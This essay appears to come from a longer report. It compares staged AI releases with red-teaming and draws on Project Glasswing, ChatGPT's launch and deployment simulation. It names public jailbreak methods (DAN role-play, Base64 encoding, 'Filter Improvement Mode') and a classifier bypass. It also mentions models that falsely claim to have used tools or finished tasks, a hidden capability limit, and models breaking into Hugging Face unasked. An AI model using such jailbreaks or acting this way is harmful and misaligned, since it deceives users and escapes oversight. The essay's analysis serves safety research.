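Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) reports that by late May, the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. The hard part was now checking, reporting and repairing them. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that almost none had been repaired and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing details (*Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). This matters because a head start protects the public only if defenders finish the repairs before it ends. Unrepaired flaws may even become more dangerous if the list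 of them leaks.

Anthropic nevertheless kept widening access. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, with security requirements for each (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). A week later, and only nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it launched Claude Fable 5, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes as Anthropic's first model of this class for everyone.

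Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards and went only to the trusted partners. When a classifier detects that a Fable user is asking about hacking, or about most topics in biology and chemistry, the system sends the request to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, and notifies the user. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. It had deliberately made the classifiers too strict so that it could release the model sooner, and planned to relax them later. Anthropic also began keeping all business customers' traffic with these models for 30 days to look for attacks, so the earlier release meant less privacy for those customers.

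Before the launch, Anthropic, outside firms and the US and British governments attacked the safeguards for thousands of hours. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality quickly, so it switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same exploit. If Anthropic is right, the bypass added little danger.

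Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) argued that applying this standard to every company would stop almost all new releases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a fragile truce. Anthropic had added a classifier against the Amazon technique, but the classifier also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

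The nine weeks with trusted partners probably could not have exposed this fault, because they were using Mythos Preview to defend software and had little reason to attack safeguards that Anthropic was still building for Fable 5. Anthropic had planned to try new safeguards on a less dangerous Opus model first, which was a better way to learn about them. The company still separates Fable models from Mythos models, and since October security professionals have been able to apply for one of three levels of access.

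### How much a small rollout learns

A rollout can fail to reveal a fault. Suppose a chatbot holds 10 million conversations a day after a full release, and a fault occurs once in 100,000 conversations, or 100 times a day. Users report 1% of the cases, so the developer gets about one report a day. If it acts after five reports and needs three days to fix the fault, the fault lasts eight days and occurs about 800 times.

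Now suppose the developer starts with 1% of the traffic for two weeks. The fault occurs about once a day, or 14 times in all. The chance that nobody reports any of them is about 87%, and the chance of five reports is less than one in a million. The developer sees nothing wrong and releases the chatbot to everyone, and the 800 cases still occur.

If automatic monitoring instead catches half the cases, the developer has five examples after about 10 cases. Three more occur during the repair, so the total is about 13.

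| | Users report 1% of cases | Monitoring catches half |
|---|---|---|
| Full release at once | About 800 cases | About 310 cases |
| 1% rollout for two weeks | About 14 cases, then about 800 after the full release | About 13 cases |

Monitoring also helps with the full release, because the developer has its five examples within a few hours. But about 300 people still encounter the fault while the developer fixes it, and the small rollout prevents most of those cases.

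A longer rollout would not solve the problem of missing reports. If users report only 1% of cases, the developer needs about 500 cases to get five reports, however many people have the chatbot. With 1% of the traffic, that would take 500 days. Even a developer that investigated every report would wait about 100 days for one.

These are averages, and real cases arrive irregularly, so even with monitoring there is about a 17% chance of fewer than five detections in the two weeks. The developer could reduce this risk by acting sooner, but would then spend more time on false alarms. Without good monitoring, a small stage limits harm while it lasts but may teach the developer very little.

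Warnings also have to reach somebody who can act on them, which apparently did not happen in Microsoft's trial in India.

### Staging compared with structured testing

Red-teaming and evaluations have different strengths from a staged release:

| | Structured testing | Staged release |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Days to months, before the public gets the model | Usually weeks or months, with some people already using it |
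| Cost | Testers' pay, computing and delay | Monitoring, delayed sales and harm to some users |
| Rare faults | Good for faults that a skilled attacker can find, poor for rare accidents | Good for rare accidents if monitoring works |
| Consent | Testers usually know the risks and agree to them | Varies, and other people may be affected |
| Reversibility | Usually easy, unless an agent acts outside the test | Access to a hosted model, yes; its effects and published weights, no |
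| Time for society to adapt | Very little | Some, if people know about the model and can prepare |

The clearest advantage of staging is the number of conversations it provides. The two-week rollout in the example has 1.4 million. If monitoring could catch every case and found none, the 3/n rule would put the fault's rate in ordinary use below about 1 in 470,000. To match this, 100 testers would have to hold 14,000 conversations each.

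Structured testing usually finds a particular danger faster than a staged release does, because a specialist can look for it directly. Staging takes longer partly because some effects are slow to appear. Solaiman estimates that serious research on a system's social effects takes at least several weeks, and sometimes years. By that estimate, nine weeks with Mythos Preview was probably too short to study much beyond software flaws, though it was enough to find many of those.

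A staged release can look cheaper than it is because it moves some of the cost of testing to users, who do much of the work for free or even pay to do it. Anthropic offered its Glasswing partners up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview, but most early users of a chatbot get only early access.

Early users' consent is also weaker than it looks, because someone who joins a waiting list accepts some risk but may not know what the developer has changed or is studying. Fable 5 launched with a hidden limit on its usefulness for AI research, which users could hardly agree to or report as a fault without knowing about it. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic dropped the policy a day later, after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage".

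How much time society gets to prepare depends on who knows about the model. GPT-2's staged public release gave universities months to study propaganda and detection. Mythos Preview gave software companies time to repair flaws, but people outside the program could not test the model or prepare for its effects on their work.

### The argument over iterative deployment

OpenAI used to treat staged release as a precaution and now treats release as part of safety research. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* argues that AI will improve through a series of increasingly useful systems, not in one sudden leap, so each system should be similar enough to the next for its lessons to carry over. Releasing each system teaches the developer about real misuse, lets society adapt to a small change and gives people the benefits sooner. OpenAI concludes that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

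GPT-3's users revealed kinds of misuse that OpenAI had not expected, which supports part of this argument. Its weak point is the assumption that each new model is only a small step beyond the last. Anthropic described Mythos Preview as a larger jump than most of its earlier releases, and the model's hacking abilities were too dangerous to study through a public release. Lessons from a model that can barely exploit a software flaw may not help much with one that can break into an operating system.

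OpenAI says that some future models may be too risky for ordinary release, and that it might limit them to trusted users or release only tools that the AI has developed. But the company has to recognise such a model before releasing it, so iterative deployment still depends on testing beforehand.

Another objection is that users bear the risk while the company gets the knowledge and the income. OpenAI can fairly reply that users also benefit, and that they lose out when a useful system is kept from them. This reply is most convincing for people who chose the product and can stop using it, but it fails for the victim of a scam that someone else wrote with the chatbot, who never agreed to the risk and gained nothing. Releasing to a small group first reduces the number of such victims but does not make the arrangement fair to them.

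A release can also push rivals to move faster. OpenAI warned in its 2018 charter of a race without time for safety, and quoted that warning in its account of GPT-3. The groups that replicated GPT-2 already had OpenAI's paper and its smaller models, so their work does not show whether rivals would have built similar systems anyway if the company had kept quiet. A product that attracts customers and investors may also affect competitors much more than a research paper does.

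The most serious objection concerns harm that a developer can't undo. OpenAI responds by combining several safeguards, watching how people use the system and withdrawing it if necessary. Fable 5's suspension shows that a company can switch off a hosted model very quickly, even one with a huge number of users. But the suspension could not have recalled weapon instructions that someone had already saved. Iterative deployment is therefore easiest to defend for faults that do limited damage each time, because the developer can learn from the early cases and prevent later ones.

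Miles Brundage, who worked on GPT-2's release and later led policy research at OpenAI, disputes the company's current account of that release. OpenAI now says it treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" that made sense only if AI would advance in a sudden leap. Brundage says the caution was justified at the time and was itself a form of iterative deployment. According to Fortune (2025), he thinks the new account supports releasing models unless there is indisputable evidence of immediate danger.

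The history supports Brundage, since OpenAI released GPT-2 in steps and studied each one before going further, which is what it now recommends. The lack of a disaster also doesn't prove that the caution was unnecessary, because OpenAI could not have known the outcome in February 2019. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly warns against deciding that the company had been silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

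The main disagreement is probably over whether a developer should need strong evidence of danger to delay a release or strong evidence of safety to go ahead. Under the first standard, most models will be released, because strong evidence of a rare or new danger is hard to get beforehand. The second will delay many useful models for a long time. The sensible standard depends on the worst plausible harm, so a model skilled at hacking should require more evidence of safety than one that writes slightly better emails.

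### Can one method replace the other?

Staged release and structured testing can partly substitute for each other in finding common, minor faults. A red team and a small rollout would both quickly reveal that a chatbot was too wordy, so using both to find that fault would be wasteful.

For most other faults, the two methods find different things. If each method found 70% of a chatbot's faults, using both would still find only 70% if they found the same ones, but 91% if the faults missed by one were no more likely to be missed by the other. The cases from GPT-3 and Fable 5 suggest that the overlap is far from complete. Ordinary customers revealed misuse of GPT-3 that OpenAI had not thought to test, while Anthropic needed people to attack Fable 5's classifiers on purpose.

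The methods also depend on each other. Under OpenAI's rules, tests of dangerous abilities help determine which safeguards a model needs before outsiders can use it. Developers can then turn faults found during a limited release into new tests, as OpenAI did with its long-running model in 2026. OpenAI concluded from that episode that testing before deployment "must be paired with close monitoring" and the ability to pause or withdraw a model.

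Releasing a model in stages can't reduce the risks that arise before it has any customers. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August 2026, OpenAI said that developing and testing its models internally was also becoming riskier. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models, which had no customers yet, for two weeks while it strengthened its own research environments and ran attacks against them. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold.

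A developer might reasonably use a 1% rollout to find out whether people dislike a chatbot's new tone, but should not use one to find out whether the chatbot can help somebody make a nerve agent, because helping even one early user do so could be catastrophic.

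## The release of ChatGPT to everyone, and other fast launches

OpenAI had used waiting lists for GPT-3 and DALL·E 2, but it let anyone sign up for ChatGPT from the first day, 30 November 2022. The company had tested the chatbot beforehand, partly in a rush. It expected a small audience, but a million people used the chatbot within five days.

People draw three different lessons from this launch. Some think OpenAI learned things from the public that it could not have learned in a laboratory. Others think the launch went well only because the model was too weak to do much damage. Still others think it proved that training and testing don't give a developer reliable control over a chatbot. Which of them is right depends on what OpenAI tested, what went wrong and how much of that the company already knew.

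### Testing before the launch

ChatGPT was a modified version of technology that OpenAI already sold to developers. It belonged to the GPT-3.5 family, which finished training in early 2022. OpenAI (2022) explains in its launch announcement that people wrote sample conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and ranked different answers to the same message. The company used these rankings to train the model by RLHF, as it had with an earlier model, InstructGPT.

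Heaven (2023) interviewed four of ChatGPT's makers for *The inside story of how ChatGPT was built*, in MIT Technology Review. The makers had used familiar methods, so they prepared for the release much as they had for earlier models and thought the same safety standard would be enough.

The ChatGPT team first gave a prototype to about 50 friends and relatives, according to The Verge's *Inside the launch — and future — of ChatGPT* (2024). Nick Turley, now ChatGPT's head of product, emailed each of them every day to ask how it was going. About 10% used the chatbot daily, and two company founders talked to it for 12 to 16 hours a day.

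OpenAI's staff disagree about how encouraging the private beta was. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told Fortune that testers hadn't taken to the chatbot as OpenAI had hoped because they didn't know what to talk to it about (Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*). Liam Fedus, who worked on the model, told Heaven that the beta had given the team confidence that people might enjoy it. Both were discussing whether people would like the product. Fifty friends and relatives could help answer that question, but few of them had any reason to ask for malware or racist jokes.

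OpenAI shelved the chatbot for a while and tried to build expert assistants for particular professions, though it lacked some of the training data it needed. It returned to ChatGPT in November. Forbes, quoted by Willison (2025), reported that the expert assistants had failed to catch on inside the company and that tools such as Stable Diffusion had made AI suddenly popular. Some staff wanted to wait for GPT-4 or at least a more polished product. Others, according to the New York Times, worried that a competitor would launch first. John Schulman, one of OpenAI's founders, made the final decision with two weeks left in November.

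By then most of the system existed, but nobody had tested its security weaknesses. The team cancelled its Thanksgiving plans and spent much of the two weeks on red-teaming. Jan Leike, who then led OpenAI's alignment team, told Heaven that "everybody at OpenAI sat down and tried to break the model". Outside groups did the same, and trusted users sent in comments.

OpenAI had also hired the Kenyan lawyer Boru Gollo about a month before the launch to look for stereotypes about Africans and Muslims. According to Shrivastava (2023), in *From Google To Nvidia, Tech Giants Have Hired Hackers*, a Forbes article, Gollo got the chatbot to list ways to kill a Nigerian. OpenAI removed that answer before the public could get it. (The 50 or so outside experts who tested GPT-4, Gollo among them, were a different group from the 50 friends and relatives.)

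It is hard to tell how thorough the sprint was, because Leike did not say how long people spent on it. OpenAI had around 300 employees, so a full day from each would have come to about 2,400 hours, less than people spent attacking Anthropic's prototype classifiers two years later. According to an account of the launch quoted by Willison (2023), many employees, including some in safety roles, didn't notice that ChatGPT had come out. This suggests that Leike used "everybody" loosely, though employees could have tested the model without knowing its launch date.

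The tests revealed unwanted answers. Sandhini Agarwal, who worked on policy at OpenAI, said GPT-3.5 produced all the same kinds, so the risk "felt fine" for a research preview. Schulman said the main worry was invented facts. OpenAI's evaluations, which he called limited, suggested that ChatGPT was a bit more factual and safer than other models, and the company decided to release it.

This reasoning relied on a comparison with older models and left out the size of the audience. A chatbot that fails half as often as its predecessor but has 20 times as many users will give ten times as many bad answers. OpenAI expected far fewer users than ChatGPT attracted. The Verge reports that most employees in an internal poll guessed between 10,000 and 50,000, and that when someone suggested a million, others called it wildly optimistic. In the account that Willison quotes, the highest guess was 100,000,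 though that may have been a separate betting pool. Nobody has said that these guesses influenced the launch decision, but a company expecting 50,000 users would reasonably accept faults that look much worse with 30 million.

### Open to everyone, but with some limits

OpenAI launched ChatGPT as a mass release, with no waiting list and no cap on the number of users, but it did set some limits. Users needed an account, and OpenAI had trained the model to refuse some requests. A separate filter, OpenAI's Moderation API, warned users about certain kinds of unsafe content or blocked them, though the company said it expected the filter to miss some bad content and flag some harmless content.

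Demand also limited access to ChatGPT, which nobody had planned. Users in Japan crashed the site within hours of the launch, while the researchers in San Francisco were asleep, and people soon got used to seeing a message that ChatGPT was at capacity.

OpenAI also published a list of known faults. ChatGPT sometimes wrote false answers that sounded plausible, and it could claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question. It was too wordy, and it usually guessed what an unclear question meant instead of asking. It sometimes obeyed harmful instructions or showed bias.

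The company gave three reasons why invented facts were hard to fix:

- During reinforcement learning, it had no reliable source of truth to score answers against.
- Training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly.
- When people write sample answers for a model to copy, they use what they know themselves. The right answer for the model depends on what the model knows, so copying a confident person can teach it to bluff.

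In its announcement, OpenAI asked users to report bad answers through a form and offered prizes of up to $500 in credit for its services. The company was especially interested in harmful answers that people might get without trying to provoke them. It also hoped to hear about problems it did not yet know of.

### The first months

According to Kahn, people used ChatGPT on its first day to fix computer code, write a cookie recipe and a *Seinfeld* script, answer medical questions and do homework. Two months after the launch, it had more than 30 million users.

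Some users immediately tried to get around ChatGPT's restrictions, and got it to write malware that steals credit card numbers and songs about God's love for rapist priests. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, collected stranger examples in December 2022. ChatGPT would explain how to hotwire a car if the user encoded the request in Base64, and it would ignore its usual restrictions if told it was in "Filter Improvement Mode".

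Other users easily got false or biased answers. Many schools banned ChatGPT because they feared cheating. Users also spent much more time testing its political opinions than Schulman had expected, and he thought OpenAI could have collected better training data to reduce the problem.

Within weeks OpenAI began updating the chatbot, first addressing complaints such as its wordiness. Staff discussed how to fix each of the worst answers people had found. Some had gone viral on Twitter, and users had reported others privately. The company added jailbreaks to its training and test data. It also began what it called adversarial training, in which one chatbot writes attacks on another and the successful attacks become examples of what the second should refuse.

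Invented facts were harder to fix, and two years after the launch Turley told The Verge that they were still a problem. He said that early users had been comfortable checking ChatGPT's answers, but that most people are not engineers and should be able to rely on it like any other tool.

### A year of public jailbreaks

*Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best record of how users tried to get around ChatGPT's safeguards. It covers 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 on Reddit, Discord and other websites, and in existing datasets. Of these, 1,405 were jailbreaks, mostly aimed at ChatGPT.

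The title comes from the best-known family of jailbreaks, DAN, short for "do anything now". The user tells ChatGPT to play a character called DAN who does not have to follow OpenAI's rules. In one version, DAN starts with ten tokens and loses five for each refusal. Shen and colleagues first found it on Reddit on 8 January 2023. Variants appeared on other forums about a month later and kept coming until October, when the researchers think OpenAI's fixes may have stopped them from working.

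In total, 803 accounts shared at least one jailbreak. Most belonged to amateurs, and 632 did so only once. But 28 accounts shared jailbreaks over more than 100 days, averaging nine each. The most persistent was a Discord user who refined and shared 36 over 250 days and quickly adapted them to GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

Successful jailbreak ideas seem to have spread while the rest disappeared. The researchers sorted similar prompts into 131 groups. Over 90% of the groups had fewer than nine prompts, and these averaged 42 days and about two accounts sharing them. The larger groups averaged 208 days and 24 accounts. One group began on Discord and took 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because the people sharing its prompts had asked each other not to post them publicly, to avoid alerting the developers. Before then, OpenAI could not have learned about these jailbreaks by reading public forums,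 though it could have looked for them in its own logs.

These numbers don't measure how often ChatGPT failed. The researchers chose forums where people share jailbreaks, so the 9% in their collection doesn't apply to ordinary conversations. They also relied mainly on users' own labels, and a prompt that someone calls a jailbreak may not work. The collection is better evidence of how much effort users put into jailbreaking. A red team could easily have invented DAN in an afternoon, but it would not have spent a year, as users did, making hundreds of small changes to see which ones got past each fix.

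### Which problems could testers have found?

| What happened | What OpenAI knew before the launch | Kind of problem |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks by role-play or encoding | That jailbreaks were possible, though perhaps not these ones | Testers could have found it |
| Malware and offensive songs | That the model sometimes obeyed harmful instructions | Testers could have found it |
| Invented facts | Its main worry, listed in the announcement | Known and accepted |
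| Biased answers | Listed in the announcement, and Gollo had found examples | Known and accepted |
| Wordy answers | Listed in the announcement | Known and accepted |
| Arguments about the chatbot's politics | That it could be biased, but not how much people would care | Partly known |
| School bans | Probably little | Outside a red team's work |
| A race among companies | That rivals might launch first | Outside a red team's work |

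Testers could have found the jailbreaks because similar tricks were already public. Earlier in 2022, Anthropic had described how its staff got a chatbot to misbehave by asking it to play a malevolent character. Agarwal told Heaven that OpenAI had not "completely missed" the jailbreaks, and Leike said the company had known they were possible. More red-teaming would therefore have found more jailbreaks but probably raised no new kind of concern.

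OpenAI had decided to live with the known faults. Leike gave the best argument for that decision: the same basic models had been on sale to developers for almost a year, so anyone who wanted to generate spam or false medical advice with GPT-3.5 could already have done so. Schulman added that ChatGPT scored about the same as those models on standard benchmarks but was easier to use.

The argument works well for skilled attackers, who gained little from a friendlier interface, but less well for everyone else. A developer who pays for access to a model probably knows that it makes things up, but a student with a deadline may not. Even if the chatbot's faults stayed the same, making it easy to use changed who encountered them and how many people did. Agarwal similarly said that ChatGPT's popularity had turned known issues into critical ones.

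The race among companies began almost immediately. Google reportedly declared a "code red", and in January Microsoft announced a new investment in OpenAI of up to $10 billion. Microsoft presented the new Bing ten weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and Google opened Bard six weeks after that, although employees had warned that it was not ready. Both companies had been working on chatbots for years, but ChatGPT probably made their managers less willing to wait.

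No red team could have found this by talking to the chatbot. OpenAI could have foreseen it without one, since it had warned about such a race in its 2018 charter. Fear of competitors was also one of the arguments for launching ChatGPT early. The people who made the decision apparently thought a race was already under way, and their launch sped it up.

### Other fast launches

Other chatbots had surprised their developers in public before ChatGPT did, and more have done so since, even though their developers had years of examples to learn from.

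| Launch | Testing beforehand | Main fault | What the developer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | User studies and stress tests | Racist posts | Withdrew it within a day |
| BlenderBot 3, August 2022 | Safety and bias tests | Antisemitic remarks and false political claims | Kept it open and used the conversations for training |
| Galactica, November 2022 | Benchmarks for bias and toxicity | Invented science | Withdrew the demonstration after three days |
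| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Small beta, red-teaming and limited evaluations | Jailbreaks, invented facts and bias | Kept it open and began updates within weeks |
| Grok, July 2025 | Little public detail | Praise for Hitler | Reversed an update after 16 hours |
| Grok, January 2026 | Little public detail | Sexualised pictures of real people | Restricted the feature in steps by mid-January |

Microsoft released Tay on Twitter, where users quickly got it to post racist messages, and its failure became a standard warning about public chatbots. Peter Lee, a Microsoft vice president, apologised and wrote that the company had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

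Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022) describes the precautions Meta took before launching the chatbot, including safety tests, filters and a method for ignoring feedback from people who seemed to be trying to corrupt it. Only adults in the United States could use it, and they had to agree not to provoke offensive answers on purpose. In *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot*, Hearing (2022) reported for Fortune that within days of the launch the chatbot was repeating stereotypes about Jews and seemed unsure whether Joe Biden was president.

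Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, called the offensive answers "painful" but defended public demonstrations as necessary for building better chatbots. She said users had flagged only 0.11% of the chatbot's replies as inappropriate.

That figure was probably much too low. Xu, Ju and colleagues (2023) reported in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* that paid workers who later rated a sample of replies from the demonstration considered 1.1% inappropriate, ten times the earlier figure. The feedback button had therefore missed most of the bad replies. The workers also thought that 46% of the replies users had flagged as inappropriate were fine.

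About 30% of BlenderBot's users attacked it or sent it abuse, despite their promise. In ordinary conversations, 0.6% of the chatbot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 2.4% in hostile ones. A typical conversation contained about 12 replies, so if each reply carried the same independent risk, around 7% of ordinary conversations and more than a quarter of hostile ones would have included at least one inappropriate reply. The real shares are probably lower, because inappropriate replies tend to occur in the same conversations.

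Meta trained Galactica, a language model for science, on data including 48 million papers, and promoted it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopaedia articles. According to VentureBeat, the company took down the public demo on 17 November 2022, three days after launch, because its plausible but false answers appalled people. The code stayed available, as The Conversation noted, so anyone able to run the model could still use it.

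ChatGPT came out 13 days later with the same fault and became a huge success. This was probably partly because Meta had offered Galactica for work where a convincing falsehood is especially harmful, while OpenAI had offered a general chatbot for people to try. Agarwal told Heaven that context mattered for Google and Microsoft too, because a single false answer became a big issue when it came from a search engine. How quickly a company withdraws a chatbot is therefore a poor measure of how bad the fault is, because it also depends on what the company promised and how much it wants to keep the product.

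Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that answers people publicly on X, his social network. In July 2025 it praised Hitler in several posts. xAI apologized and said the cause was an update to code outside the language model. The update, which was active for 16 hours, had added old instructions that made Grok echo extremist posts by users. Tests of the model alone could not have caught this, but a short test of the whole system on a few hostile posts might have.

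The second case is harder to excuse. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok to edit photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised pictures. The victims had not agreed to take part in any experiment. X limited the feature to paying users on 9 January and announced a block on such edits five days later. Sexual images are among the first things testers of an image generator look for, and OpenAI's testers had looked for them in DALL·E 2 in 2022.

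### What the public taught OpenAI

Leike thinks it is very hard to anticipate a chatbot's real safety problems before people use it. Good evidence supports this for problems that depend on people's choices. OpenAI did not foresee how many people would sign up or how much they would care about the chatbot's politics, and 50 friends and relatives could not have told the company.

BlenderBot provides some evidence that real conversations also make better training material. Xu and colleagues argue that paid workers talk about different subjects than real users do, so a chatbot trained only on the workers' conversations may be less safe in public. They used the public conversations to train a new version, and the share of replies that raters judged good rose from 85.3% to 94.4%.

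But OpenAI already knew about most of ChatGPT's faults. Its announcement had listed invented facts, bias and harmful answers, and its staff knew about jailbreaks. The public mainly supplied thousands of examples, which are valuable for training, rather than discovering faults that no laboratory could find.

OpenAI did not need a mass release of ChatGPT to learn from its users. Most employees expected no more than 50,000 users, and the company evidently thought that would be enough to learn what it wanted. It could have admitted the first 50,000 people and put the rest on a waiting list, as it had done for DALL·E 2. For the experiments in their paper, BlenderBot's researchers managed with fewer than 230,000 conversations collected over more than three months.

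A cap on users would have hidden some effects. A school is unlikely to ban a chatbot that only a few of its students can use, and Google would probably not have declared an emergency over 50,000 users. These are the clearest cases of effects that only a mass release could reveal, but the release also caused them. A developer that wants to learn about such effects this way has to accept that everyone else will live with the result.

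### The weakness of the model

Nobody has linked the launch of ChatGPT to a catastrophe, and the simplest explanation is that the model couldn't do much. According to Fedus, it "couldn't even do arithmetic". A jailbreak that removes a chatbot's restrictions is only as dangerous as the help the chatbot can then give, and in 2022 that help was often a clumsy version of something already on the internet.

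OpenAI seems to have judged a model's risk by its ability. It released ChatGPT after a two-week sprint. GPT-4, a stronger model, had finished training in August 2022, but the company kept testing it until March 2023.

The break-in at Hugging Face and the suspension of Fable 5 suggest that more recent models would be much riskier to release in the same way. Brockman said OpenAI had to work "very closely" with the US administration before it released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026 (Fortune, 2026). Neither the government nor OpenAI had treated ChatGPT as needing this kind of attention.

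Still, the launch was not harmless, so it goes too far to say that only the model's weakness prevented harm. The Verge lists spam, scams and college essays among ChatGPT's most distinctive uses, and its invented facts have turned up in court filings. Nobody knows how many people followed bad medical or legal advice in the first few months, because OpenAI had no way to see what they did after closing the chat.

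Some harms also depend little on a model's technical ability. GPT-4o's flattery in 2025 was dangerous because hundreds of millions of people used the chatbot and some trusted it with important decisions. A weaker model could have flattered them too. Grok's fake pictures required only an ordinary image generator.

Before releasing ChatGPT, OpenAI had watched developers use similar models for almost a year and had stopped hundreds of attempts to misuse GPT-3. This gave it fair evidence that the public could do only limited damage with ChatGPT. A company releasing a model that can do something new has no such record, so the success of ChatGPT's launch is a weak argument for launching that model the same way.

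### Scott Alexander's argument about control

In the most pessimistic account, published on Astral Codex Ten less than two weeks after the launch, Alexander argued that OpenAI had worked remarkably hard to stop ChatGPT from saying offensive things, using the best methods that some of the world's smartest people knew, and had failed. He thought it was bad news that a leading AI company could not control its AI, whether or not offensive jokes matter.

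He had three more specific objections to RLHF. The first was that it makes failures rarer without eliminating them. Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model never to describe violence, and needed about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. If each further halving took another 6,000, which is only a guess, a thousandfold reduction would take about 60,000. ChatGPT's audience grew from one million to 30 million in two months, so OpenAI would have needed to halve the failure rate almost five times in that period just to stop the number of failures from rising.

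Alexander also pointed out that the aims of the training conflict. Raters want answers to be helpful, true and inoffensive, but punishing a chatbot for unhelpful answers may teach it to make things up. In his example, ChatGPT avoided saying that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question sounded offensive. OpenAI partly acknowledged this conflict in its announcement, writing that training the model to be more cautious made it refuse questions it could answer.

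His third objection was that the method would offer no protection against a future AI clever enough to behave well while people were watching and do something else later. He thought ChatGPT was not capable of this.

The next year supported the first objection, as OpenAI kept repairing ChatGPT while Shen and colleagues kept finding new jailbreaks. Alexander had also predicted that OpenAI would probably solve the problem that was embarrassing it at the time, and that within months or years chatbots might reach the usual standard of computer security, where only spy agencies and "a few obsessives" can break in. This has turned out roughly right for the best-protected subjects. By 2025, it took people thousands of hours of attacks on Anthropic's classifiers to find a universal jailbreak.

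One reply is that a jailbroken chatbot is still under human control, because it does what the user asks instead of what the developer wants. This is a fair description of DAN, so ChatGPT's launch was poor evidence for fears of an AI with its own aims. But it does little to excuse OpenAI, which had promised to refuse certain requests and could not keep that promise. The incidents of 2026 are also harder to explain this way, since nobody had asked OpenAI's models to break into Hugging Face.

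Partial control is still worth having. Red-teaming removed the answer that Gollo found, and Agarwal said ChatGPT was very good at refusing bad requests, although it was also easy to write prompts that got around the refusals. A safeguard that stops most people is probably good enough for a chatbot that gives mediocre advice on hotwiring cars.

OpenAI's researchers did not claim more than this. Leike told Heaven that training on jailbreaks could make them a lot more difficult, but he was not sure they would ever disappear. Later in 2023, he and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company, which was trying to build AI much smarter than people, had no solution for controlling it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against building such systems, quotes that admission in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs* to support a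 position close to Alexander's.

Alexander suspected that OpenAI had released ChatGPT mainly to use the public as "free labor" for finding faults. He expected this to work for ChatGPT, GPT-4 and perhaps a few models after them. It would stop working, he wrote, as soon as a single failure could be disastrous, because the method depends on learning from failures. Leike's plan of watching what people do and then reacting has the same limit. A developer with a more dangerous model has to find out how the public is likely to use it before releasing it.

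## Testing a new model on records of past public use

A company with a popular chatbot has records of what the public asks it. Before releasing a new model, the company can replay parts of those conversations to the model and see how it answers. OpenAI calls this deployment simulation and has used it for several models since GPT-5.4, which came out in March 2026. The method provides some of the information a launch would, without exposing users to the new model's faults.

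### How deployment simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, set out five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody has listed yet.
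4. Add any new faults to the list, then have an AI grader check the replies for each fault. The share of replies with a fault is the forecast of its failure rate.
5. After the release, run the same checks on real conversations with the new model and compare the results with the forecast.

Suppose a user asks the old model to divide a €180 bill among four people, and it answers €45 each. The user then asks what that is in pounds at today's rate. The old model looks up the rate and answers, and the user says thanks.

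OpenAI would keep the conversation up to and including the question about pounds and give it to the new model. Suppose the new model replies that it looked up the rate and the answer is £39, but it never ran a search. The grader marks this as lying about tools. If 200 of 100,000 replies have the same fault, the forecast for after release is 200 per 100,000. If the rate after release is 300 per 100,000, the forecast was too low by a factor of 1.5.

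This method uses questions that users have already asked, so testers don't have to guess what they will ask. The answers still have to be checked for faults, and AI models do most of the checking.

### Results for the GPT-5 series

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI used about 1.3 million conversations from the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of fault. Eleven involved forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task or to be working on it in the background.

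The researchers compared the simulation with OpenAI's usual test, a set of hard prompts taken from real conversations that earlier models had handled badly. This test covers only nine of the 20 faults. In 13 cases, the rate of one of these nine faults changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted whether the rate would rise or fall in 12 of those cases (92%), compared with seven (54%) for the hard prompts.

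Three of the six wrong predictions from the hard prompts concerned extremism. Every model had passed all the extremism prompts, so the test could not predict a change in either direction. Without extremism, the simulation would have got nine out of ten predictions right and the hard prompts seven out of ten, a much smaller lead.

The 92% figure also covers only rates that turned out to change a lot. A developer can't know beforehand which rates those will be and sees only the size of the predicted changes. In the published figures for the same nine faults, the simulation predicted that the rate would change by a factor of at least 1.5 in 12 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them, which is still useful for a launch decision.

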